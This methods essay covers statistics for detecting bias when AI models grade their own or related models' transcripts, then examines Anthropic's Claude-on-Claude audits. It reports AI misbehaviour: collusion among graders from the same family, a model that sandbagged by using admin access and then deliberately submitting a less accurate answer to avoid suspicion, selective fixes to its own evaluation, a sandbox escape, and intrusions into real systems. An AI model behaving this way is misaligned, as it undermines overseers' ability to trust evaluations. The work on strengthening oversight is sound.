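Once a second grader has re-rated the work, the researcher can compare the two sets of verdicts, estimate how many cases the first grader missed and correct the reported rate. Suppose a model produces 200 transcripts, grades them itself for misbehaviour and flags 20. A second grader who hasn't seen those verdicts flags 40, including 18 of the 20 the model flagged.

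| | Second grader flags | Second grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grader flags | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Self-grader passes | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

### Agreement, kappa and direction

The graders agree on 18 + 158 = 176 of the 200 transcripts, or 88%. Much of this agreement would arise by chance, because both graders pass most transcripts. If one flagged 10% at random and the other 20%, they would both flag 2% and both pass 72%, and so agree on 74%. Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could have been:

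kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 0.54

If each grader had flagged 30 transcripts, again with 18 in common, the 24 disagreements would split 12 to 12 instead of 22 to 2. Agreement would still be 88%, and kappa would be almost the same at 0.53. But both graders would report misbehaviour in 15% of transcripts, whereas in the original example one reports 10% and the other 20%.

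The direction of disagreements matters most here because self-grading bias is an error in one direction. Random errors make individual verdicts unreliable but partly cancel out in a rate. Kappa can even be higher when disagreements mostly go one way. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes a pair of tables in which graders agree on 60 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.17 when the 40 disagreements split 20 to 20, and 0.24 when they split 35 to 5.

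*McNemar's test* looks only at the disagreements. If neither grader were stricter, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way:

χ² = (22 − 2)² ÷ (22 + 2) = 16.7

The statistic is zero for a 12-to-12 split, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Twenty-four fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 2 only about four times in 100,000.

When there are few disagreements, the version of the test can change the result. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five versions, finds the standard exact test too cautious, and recommends the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. For a split of 7 to 1, this lowers *p* from 0.070 to 0.039. Even the mid-*p* test can't reach significance with fewer than five disagreements, and with exactly five,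 all must be in the same direction.

A significant result means that one grader is stricter than the other on these transcripts. It doesn't show whether the self-grader is lenient in general, favours its own work, or is accurate while the second grader is too harsh.

### When misbehaviour is rare

Suppose two graders each flag one of the same 100 transcripts, but not the same one. They agree on 98% of the transcripts, and chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is about −0.01. Neither figure is much use, because 98% looks excellent even though the graders never flagged the same transcript, and a kappa near zero suggests guessing even though each grader may have found one difficult case.

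The cause is the imbalance between flags and passes. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when graders use both categories about equally and 0.32 when one category dominates. They recommend the B-statistic, which is less sensitive to imbalance. In the rare-event example it would be 0.98, which again hides that the graders have no flags in common.

Publishing the full two-by-two table avoids the problem. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, recommends this and discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone. It also recommends reporting *positive percent agreement*, the share of the second grader's flags that the first grader also flagged, separately from *negative percent agreement*, the share of the second grader's passes that the first grader also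 passed. In the rare-event example, these are 0% (0 of 1) and 99% (98 of 99), and the "0 of 1" shows that the sample is too small to draw any conclusions about missed cases.

### Correcting the reported rate

If the second grader is accurate enough to serve as the reference, the same two percentages are the self-grader's *sensitivity* and *specificity*. Its sensitivity is 18/40, or 45%, so it misses more than half of the real cases. Its specificity is 158/160, or 98.75%, so it rarely flags a good transcript.

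The rate a grader reports combines the real cases it catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the self-grader, the corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.9875 − 1) ÷ (0.45 + 0.9875 − 1) = 0.0875 ÷ 0.4375 = 0.20, or 20%, which is twice the reported 10%.

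For these 200 transcripts, the calculation only returns the second grader's rate. It becomes useful when the self-grader has graded many more transcripts than anyone can re-rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and added a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the sensitivity, the specificity and the observed rate.

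The interval is often wide. If the self-grader flags 10% of a new batch of 200 transcripts, the corrected estimate is about 20%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 34%. With 2,000 new transcripts, the interval is still 12% to 28%. Grading more would hardly narrow it, because the sensitivity estimate is based on only 40 real cases, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%.

The second grader's verdicts on the original 200 transcripts, used on their own, give a narrower interval, 15% to 26%. If those 200 are a random sample of the whole study, the researcher should report the second grader's rate. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of model answers. They tested seven model graders, and none was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to give a better estimate than the same number of human labels used directly.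 By their formula, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to do so, even in the most favourable case.

A method called PPI++ combines the two sources. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as:

estimate = second grader's rate in the sample + λ × (first grader's rate overall − first grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose the self-grader flags 12% of all transcripts but only 10% of the re-rated sample. The sample then probably contains slightly too few cases. The best value of λ here is about 0.78, so the estimate rises from 20% to 21.6%. For a worse grader, λ would be closer to zero, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the re-rated sample.

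PPI++ needs a re-rated sample that resembles the rest of the study. Lee and colleagues show that the older formula stays accurate when misbehaviour is more common in the new work than in the sample, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Transcripts from the same task are not independent, and the confidence interval should allow for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It corrected the results using the model's sensitivity (61/70) and specificity (91/94), and calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers rather than single pairs. It also states that the sample behind those two figures contained no pairs of human reviews, so the assumption that they apply to such pairs is plausible but untested.

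### When the error rates differ between models

Suppose the self-grader also grades another model's transcripts. The true rate is again 20% and the specificity is the same, but the grader catches 80% of the real cases.

| Author | True rate | Sensitivity | Observed rate | Corrected separately | Corrected with 45% for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's own model | 20% | 45% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
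| Another model | 20% | 80% | 17% | 20% | 36% |

The two models' raw grades differ by seven points even though the models misbehave equally often. This is because the grader's sensitivity differs by 35 points between them, which equal leniency towards both could not produce. The grader may favour its own model, or it may find its own failures harder to recognise. If each sensitivity were estimated from 40 real cases of misbehaviour, the 95% interval for the 35-point difference would run from about 15 to 55 points.

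Correcting both models with one model's sensitivity widens the false gap between them from seven points to 16. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. A shared correction divides the observed gap by a single J, so it enlarges any false difference along with any real one.

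Fiedler shows how badly this can fail on real data. Mistral Large graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true lead, measured with an answer key, was 4.8 points.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
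| PPI++, separately for each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the wrong model ahead by an even larger margin than the raw grades had, and its interval excluded the true value. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Separate corrections removed the false certainty but were too imprecise to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead.

A shared correction can also mislead when the error rates look similar. On mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, the measured difference in J was compatible with zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler recommends re-rating work from every model in the comparison, reporting J for each, and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between models.

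### When the second grader is wrong

The correction converts the self-grader's rate to the second grader's standard, which may itself be wrong. If both graders missed misbehaviour in ten of the 200 transcripts, the true rate would be 50/200, or 25%, and the self-grader's sensitivity would be 36%, but the corrected rate would still be 20%.

The second grader may also be too strict. If 15 of its 22 additional flags were mistakes, there would be only 25 real cases, a rate of 12.5%, and the self-grader would have caught 72% of them. The two-by-two table and the result of McNemar's test would be the same. For this reason, the FDA reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with the best available standard and uses "percent agreement" for other comparisons.

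The second grader's instructions can affect the result more than the choice of grader. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited commercial AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. A model reviewed 1,295 suspected errors and confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction, but 79.0% under a lenient one. Changing the model family under the strict instruction raised the share of notes with a confirmed error from 27.8% to 54.8%. Reports that give a corrected rate should therefore include the second grader's instructions.

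If earlier research has established the reference's error rates, formulas can correct the result for them. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of medical test studies, describes several of these formulas, including one that gives upper and lower limits instead of a single value. These error rates are rarely available for a model grader, so the practical alternative is to have a qualified person check part of the second grader's work too.

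### Which items to re-rate, and how many

A simple random sample is the easiest to analyse, because every item counts equally. But if misbehaviour is rare, raters spend most of their effort on uneventful transcripts. The researcher can instead sample flagged and borderline items more heavily, then weight the results so that they represent the full study.

Suppose the self-grader has flagged 200 of 2,000 transcripts.

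| Self-grader's verdict | Transcripts | Re-rated | Weight | Second grader flags | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Passed | 1,800 | 90 | 20 | 11 | 220 |

Each group's weight is the number of transcripts in the group divided by the number re-rated. With these weights, the estimated total is 400 real cases, or 20% of the transcripts, and the self-grader's sensitivity is 180/400, or 45%. Without them, its sensitivity would appear to be 90/101, or 89%. The FDA warns about this error, which makes a poor grader look good because the sample over-represents the cases it caught.

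Most of the uncertainty is in the second row. Finding 11 missed cases among 90 transcripts is consistent with about 125 to 370 among all 1,800. Since self-grading bias mainly produces missed cases, further re-rating should focus on transcripts that the self-grader passed, starting with those just below its threshold. These borderline transcripts form a third row with its own weight.

Re-rating only the flagged items can't reveal missed cases. Fox and colleagues gave a physician 21 errors that their model reviewers had confirmed, mixed with nine they had rejected, without saying which were which. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 but also judged all nine rejected items to be errors. The nine came from rejections that the reviewers had rated important, so they don't represent all rejections, but they showed that the reviewers had been strict in confirming errors, which a check of only the confirmed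 errors would have missed.

Estimating a sensitivity near 45% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 95 transcripts that contain misbehaviour. If 20% of all transcripts contain it, a random sample needs about 475 transcripts to include that many. If 1% do, it needs 9,500, which would take a person 950 hours at six minutes each.

Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 re-rated items give an interval for the corrected rate less than ten points wide when sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 70% and the grader reports a rate of 30%. They suggest starting with a pilot of about ten items of each true label and using its error rates to divide the remaining re-ratings between the labels. Even if the second grader finds no missed cases among 100 randomly chosen passes, up to about 3% of all passes could still be wrong, or 54 of the 1,800.

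### Settling disagreements without erasing them

A third grader can help explain the disagreements, but the original verdicts should stay in the record. Suppose a third grader examines the 24 disagreements in the first example and sides with the self-grader on six, and the researcher overwrites the second grader's verdicts on those six. Agreement rises from 88% to 91%. This procedure cannot lower agreement, because each change turns a disagreement into an agreement and nobody rechecks the 176 items on which the first two graders agreed.

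The FDA advises against publishing such a revised table. The third grader should also grade a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Scaling the sample's results up to all the agreements gives an estimate of how often both graders were wrong on the same item, provided that the third grader's verdicts are reliable.

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a test for respiratory infections, shows how to report the results of a third test used to check disagreements. The new test and the comparison test disagreed on 86 results, 45 in one direction and 41 in the other. A third test agreed with the new test on 55 of these and with the comparison test on 31. The study reported these figures but left the original results unchanged, because the third test could also be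 wrong.

Graders sometimes answer "unsure". Dropping those items can bias the result, so the researcher can calculate it twice, counting them first as flags and then as passes.

### Reading two published agreement tables

*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems plan molecular cloning experiments. GPT-6 Astra, one of the systems tested, also judged the written plans on ten of the 15 design tasks, so it graded its own plans. Claude Mythos 5.1 then regraded the design attempts of six systems without seeing the reported outcomes.

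| Attempts | Re-graded | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 387 of 450 | 89.7% | 0.76 |
| Six tasks with experimental records | 137 of 180 | 99.3% | 0.98 |
| Nine construction tasks | 250 of 270 | 84.4% | 0.65 |

The overall kappa combines two sets of tasks that were graded differently. For five of the six tasks with experimental records, the original grading used only automatic checks, with no model judge. All nine construction tasks used GPT-6 Astra's judgment, so their kappa of 0.65 is the relevant figure for self-grading.

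Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to grade the other 63 attempts under its safety policy. Overall agreement would have been 77% if it had disagreed on all of them and 91% if it had agreed on all of them. It declined to grade only one of the 75 attempts by its sibling Claude Opus 5.5, but 12 or 13 of the 75 by each other system.

The paper has no two-by-two table, but its figures are enough to work out which grading was more lenient towards GPT-6 Astra. Agreement of 85.5% on 62 attempts means nine disagreements. A kappa of 0.72 is possible only if all nine went the same way, with 25 to 28 passes in one grading and 34 to 37 in the other. GPT-6 Astra never had more than 33 reported passes at any setting, so the outside grader, Claude Mythos 5.1, must have passed more attempts than the official grading did. Self-preference would produce the opposite result.

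The same reasoning applies to at least eight of the ten disagreements on GPT-6.1 Sol. If the re-graded attempts are the ones that produced the headline scores, it also applies to all 11 on Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Mythos 5.1 would then have passed an additional 15% of attempts by both its sibling and GPT-6 Astra, which looks more like leniency than favouritism. The official outcomes also depended on automatic checks and some manual review, so they don't reflect GPT-6 Astra's judgment alone. Sivakumar and colleagues note that agreement between graders does not establish scientific validity.

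In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained a model to refuse to act on conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Two model sessions rated the replies without knowing which version of the model had written them.

| What the sessions rated | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to requests to act on a flawed analysis | 160 of 160 | 1.00 |
| A selected check for wrongly rejected claims | 22 of 24 | 0.70 |
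| Tasks with a checkable answer | 100 of 150 | 0.35 |

About 56 of the 160 replies were correct refusals, so the perfect kappa is not a result of rare events. But nobody recorded which models did the rating. If both sessions used the same model, the perfect kappa shows only that its verdicts were repeatable. One more disagreement among the 24 items could have lowered the 0.70 to about 0.5. Yin attributes the 0.35 to a systematic difference in how the sessions applied the rubric. A third grader settled some of the disagreements, but the individual verdicts are unpublished, so readers can't check their direction.

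The two sessions' ratings differed far more from those of the automatic judge that had supplied the training reward than from each other. For a comparison model trained on mismatched claims and answers, the judge rated 56.2% of replies correct, while the sessions rated 5.0% correct.

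## How AI developers check graders from their own model family

AI developers also use grades from related models to help decide whether to release a new one. They publish their pre-release tests in *system cards*, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Much of the evidence in Anthropic's cards comes from Claude models that read transcripts of other Claude models and score their behaviour.

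These checks sometimes have to be quick. In February 2026 Anthropic set aside 24 hours to look for dangerous behaviour in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before making it widely available to staff.

### How Claude models audit each other

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an automated behavioural audit. One model, the investigator, receives one of about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. It plays the user, simulates tools and tries to draw out misbehaviour. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript on several dozen qualities, such as willingness to help with fraud or to bypass human approval.

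Each tested model went through about 4,100 sessions. At six minutes a session, one person would need about 410 hours to grade one model's sessions, and some sessions contain dozens of conversations.

Claude Mythos 5 was the judge and one of the two investigators. The other was a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards. Mythos 5 was also one of the models compared, so some of the audit was self-grading in the strict sense.

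The results give some reassurance about the judge. Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 graded itself too leniently, the true gap between it and Mythos 5.1 would be larger. Equal leniency towards every Claude model would cancel out when comparing them, and Anthropic considers those comparisons the main use of the scores.

Even if the judge gave both models the same bonus, it would matter to anyone comparing Claude with another developer's model or deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The bonus may also differ between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The gap between them was slight, so a small difference in the bonus could have created it or hidden a larger one.

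The investigator can also bias the result, as the questioner could in the Bloom benchmark. If Mythos 5 gave up sooner when questioning a model from its own family, even an outside judge would find less misbehaviour in the transcripts. The fixed list of scenarios limits this problem, but the investigator still chooses how to pursue each one.

Hiding the tested model's name would not fully blind the judge, because some sessions run in Claude Code or include copies of Anthropic's internal code, which suggests that the tested model is a Claude. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in the audit, including unrealistic scenarios and too few non-English conversations, but none concerns the judge. Anthropic separately tests its models for bias as graders.

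### The risk of collusion

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that those tests exist because a Claude grader that recognises the tested model as itself or another Claude could "intentionally or accidentally" collude with it by judging its transcripts too favourably.

Accidental collusion happens when a grader's preference for its own outputs extends to those of other models in its family. Deliberate collusion would be harder to detect, because the grader could score most transcripts fairly and hide only the serious cases, so its average scores would look normal.

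There is some evidence that models treat other models from their own family differently in other situations. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, observed five models in seven settings where they dealt with other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more apparent concern for the welfare of models from their own family. This does not show that either would hide a related model's misbehaviour, and Cassel and colleagues caution that behaviour consistent with concern may have another cause.

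### Anthropic's self-preference test

Anthropic's test changes only what the grader believes about the author. A weaker model produced transcripts of an agent at work, some of which included an unacceptable action, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The researchers told the grader that either Claude or another developer's model had produced the transcript, and asked it to score how safe the behaviour was. They then compared the scores:

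label effect = score with the Claude label − score with the other label

| Grader | Effect of the Claude label on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable favouritism, especially when the system prompt reminded the grader that it was Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| An earlier version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |
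| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 points, a clear bias |

The first four rows come from the Mythos Preview card of April 2026, and the last comes from the Mythos 5.1 card of September. Anthropic measured the Mythos Preview figure on a version earlier than the final model.

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, but it may not be much more biased than Mythos Preview. An effect of just under 0.1 points can be compatible with zero in a small or noisy test, while an effect of 0.1 in a more precise test is not. The transcripts may also have differed, since Anthropic describes all of those in the September test as showing unacceptable behaviour, but only some of those in April.

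Given the effect of the reminder in the system prompt, an easy precaution is to leave out the grader's identity along with the author's name. A grader can apply a rubric without being told that it is Claude.

### What the label test cannot detect

Subtracting one score from the other removes every influence that is the same under both labels. Suppose a transcript deserves a 4 for safety. The grader adds one point for the familiar style and another because it shares the author's mistake and so misses it. The Claude label adds a further 0.1. The transcript therefore gets 6.1 with the Claude label and 6.0 with the other. The measured bias is 0.1, although the score with the Claude label is 2.1 points too high.

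Anthropic used transcripts written by a "Haiku-class" model different from all the graders, so that the test would not measure whether graders could recognize their own work. This makes the result easier to interpret, but a small label effect is weak evidence of how a grader treats transcripts it actually wrote.

The label may also have had less effect because Haiku wrote the transcripts. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small Claude models, so the transcripts probably had some of Claude's habits. A grader that detected those habits might have discounted the label naming another company's model as the author, which would shrink the difference between the two scores.

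The test also does not cover grading in the conversation where the work was done. The graders reviewed someone else's transcript, but Khullar and colleagues found the largest shifts when a model's own work appeared in its own turn.

An average can also hide rare but serious errors. A label effect of 0.1 could mean that the grader adds 0.1 points to every transcript, or that it adds five points to one transcript in 50 and nothing to the rest. The second pattern would be much worse for an audit of rare misbehaviour. Researchers could tell the two apart by reporting how often the grader misses an unacceptable action under each label, as well as the average scores.

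A fuller test would compare a Claude grader's overestimation rates on real, unlabelled transcripts from Claude and from other developers' models. An outside grader could rate the same transcripts to show whether Claude's violations are harder to spot.

### Would a grader behave differently in a test?

A model may grade more carefully than usual if it suspects that its fairness is being tested. The synthetic transcripts and the explicit statement about who wrote them could both reveal the test.

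Recent models often consider that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this and still act as usual, so the figure doesn't show how often doing so changed the model's actions.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. A judge model connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the tested model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

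Both sets of figures come from models whose own behaviour was being tested, not from models grading others, so they only make the concern plausible. Graders' awareness of a self-preference test would probably make the bias look smaller, though some might overcorrect, as Rosenthal's experimenters seemed to do when they noticed pressure on their judgment.

Researchers could insert a few falsely labelled transcripts into a grader's ordinary work. If the labels affect its grades more there than in a dedicated bias test, the test underestimates the bias.

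### When the model works on its own evaluation

A model can influence its own assessment without grading anything. Anthropic disclosed in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that the model had helped debug its own evaluations.

Correct repairs can still bias a score if the model makes them selectively. Suppose an evaluation has ten bugs that cancel out, five that each raise the model's score by a point and five that each lower it by a point. If the model finds and fixes only the five that lower its score, the score rises by five points, even though every repair is correct. On tests of dangerous abilities, the incentive could be the opposite, because a lower score makes a model look safer.

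Blinding the grader does not prevent bias from entering through changes to the evaluation code. A person or an unrelated model should review each change, and a program should rescore the same saved replies with the old and new versions of the code. Researchers should also use the same corrected code for all the models they compare and publish any score that changes substantially.

Anthropic also has Claude review its reports. For the Mythos 5.1 card, it gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, then asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Anthropic told the model to avoid earlier reviews of this kind.

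Mythos 5's review called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary" but listed three omissions. The draft mentioned two incidents similar to a reported sandbox escape only in aggregate, omitted a borderline audit result, and did not list among its blind spots that some rare but serious behaviours were thinly covered. Anthropic replied that it needed outside partners' permission to describe the two incidents, that the audit result was within the margin of error, and that no practical number of tests could measure very rare behaviours well.

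Mythos 5's review ends with a note that the model was not one of those the card evaluates. But it had been the judge and an investigator in the audit, so part of the draft it reviewed was based on its own verdicts. Its criticisms are useful because Anthropic can check and answer each one, but its approval is weaker evidence because a reviewer that shares the judge's errors would also approve a mistaken result.

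### Criticism of self-assessment in live conversations

Anthropic also uses self-grading to detect misuse. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a system in which Claude checks a conversation for misuse immediately after replying to the user. This is faster and cheaper than sending the transcript to another model. Anthropic reports that since internal use began in June 2026, the check has caught misuse that the company's purpose-built classifiers missed.

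O'Shei objects that a prompt that has persuaded Claude to help with something harmful may also persuade it that the conversation is harmless. A small separate classifier understands less of the conversation, but the prompt has not already persuaded it. In response to concerns about quality, Anthropic says the check improves as its models become more capable. O'Shei still considers the arrangement circular because the model has to report itself.

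The cases that self-assessment caught show that it adds something to the classifiers. They don't show how much misuse it misses, or whether the same Claude model would catch more in a new context. Anthropic could test this by comparing the two on the same sample of conversations. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that the model would do better in a new context, although they tested how a model judges its own actions, not a user's intentions. O'Shei recommends keeping independent controls alongside the self-check. Those controls would also limit the damage if a prompt deceived Claude.

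### Re-grading political even-handedness with GPT-5

Anthropic has also used another developer's model to check a Claude grader. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of replies to judge whether a model treats opposing political requests equally well. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the company had OpenAI's GPT-5 re-grade a subsample of 250 prompts.

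Anthropic read the two graders' verdicts in different ways. For Sonnet 4.5, it used the probabilities the model assigned to each possible verdict, and counted a pair as even-handed if the probability of that verdict was above a threshold. A pair with a 60% chance of being even-handed, for example, would pass at a threshold of 50% but fail at 70%. Anthropic could not get these probabilities from GPT-5, so it used GPT-5's written verdict. It acknowledges that it could not perfectly match the two graders' thresholds, so part of any gap between their results may come from the difference in method.

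The largest gap was in the results for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic examined it and found that the two graders had judged even-handedness differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

The manual check suggests that the Claude grader was harsher than GPT-5 on a competitor because the two graders disagreed about the rubric, not because Claude favoured its own family. A clearer rule on replies that avoid the request would remove some of this disagreement, and both graders could then score the same pairs again.

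With only two graders, the comparison cannot measure either one's self-preference. That would take a third developer's model, or people grading some of the same pairs.

### What people check

Human reviewers read only a small part of the evidence. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic's experts reviewed hundreds of transcripts by hand, while its targeted evaluations produced tens of thousands. How the researchers choose which transcripts to review therefore matters a great deal.

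Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts from Mythos Preview's tests of dangerous abilities for *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging and for anything else concerning. A researcher reviewed the 20 that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for general concern, and judged that one showed behaviour related to sandbagging.

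In that case, Mythos Preview had used administrator access to find the correct answers to a prediction task. It reasoned that submitting its nearly perfect result would look suspicious, so it submitted a less accurate one that still relied on the answers. A Claude grader can therefore flag serious misbehaviour by another Claude. The human review was also valuable, because most of the other flagged cases involved refusals, open cheating or conflicting instructions.

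The low thresholds made Sonnet 4.6 less likely to miss a case, but the researcher reviewed only flagged transcripts, so the number of missed cases is unknown. Checking a random 100 of the 980 unflagged transcripts would have taken about ten hours.

Some searches are far too large for people to do by hand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in those transcripts.

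Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. One person working full time would need about 460 years to read them at six minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four again is a useful check on the search, but with only four cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 40%. Anthropic could get a better estimate by planting a larger number of realistic incidents among the transcripts. The original mistake, though, was in choosing which transcripts to search, and no grader could have corrected that.

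### Outside reviewers and their access

Reviewers from other organisations are more independent, but they may see less of the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that the risk from misaligned models is low. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

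Claude also reviewed the risk assessment, in a separate section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The METR reviewers do not share Claude's training, but they had only the report to read. They could find weak arguments in it, but could not find transcripts that a Claude grader had wrongly passed. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of future reviews to be different, because Anthropic has announced a new policy on what independent evaluators can see.

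An outside body that runs its own tests does not depend on the developer for records of them. AISI (2026) investigated why Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's security tests, and Anthropic analysed the incident separately. Because AISI had run the test, it could examine what happened without relying on a Claude model's verdict or Anthropic's choice of transcripts.
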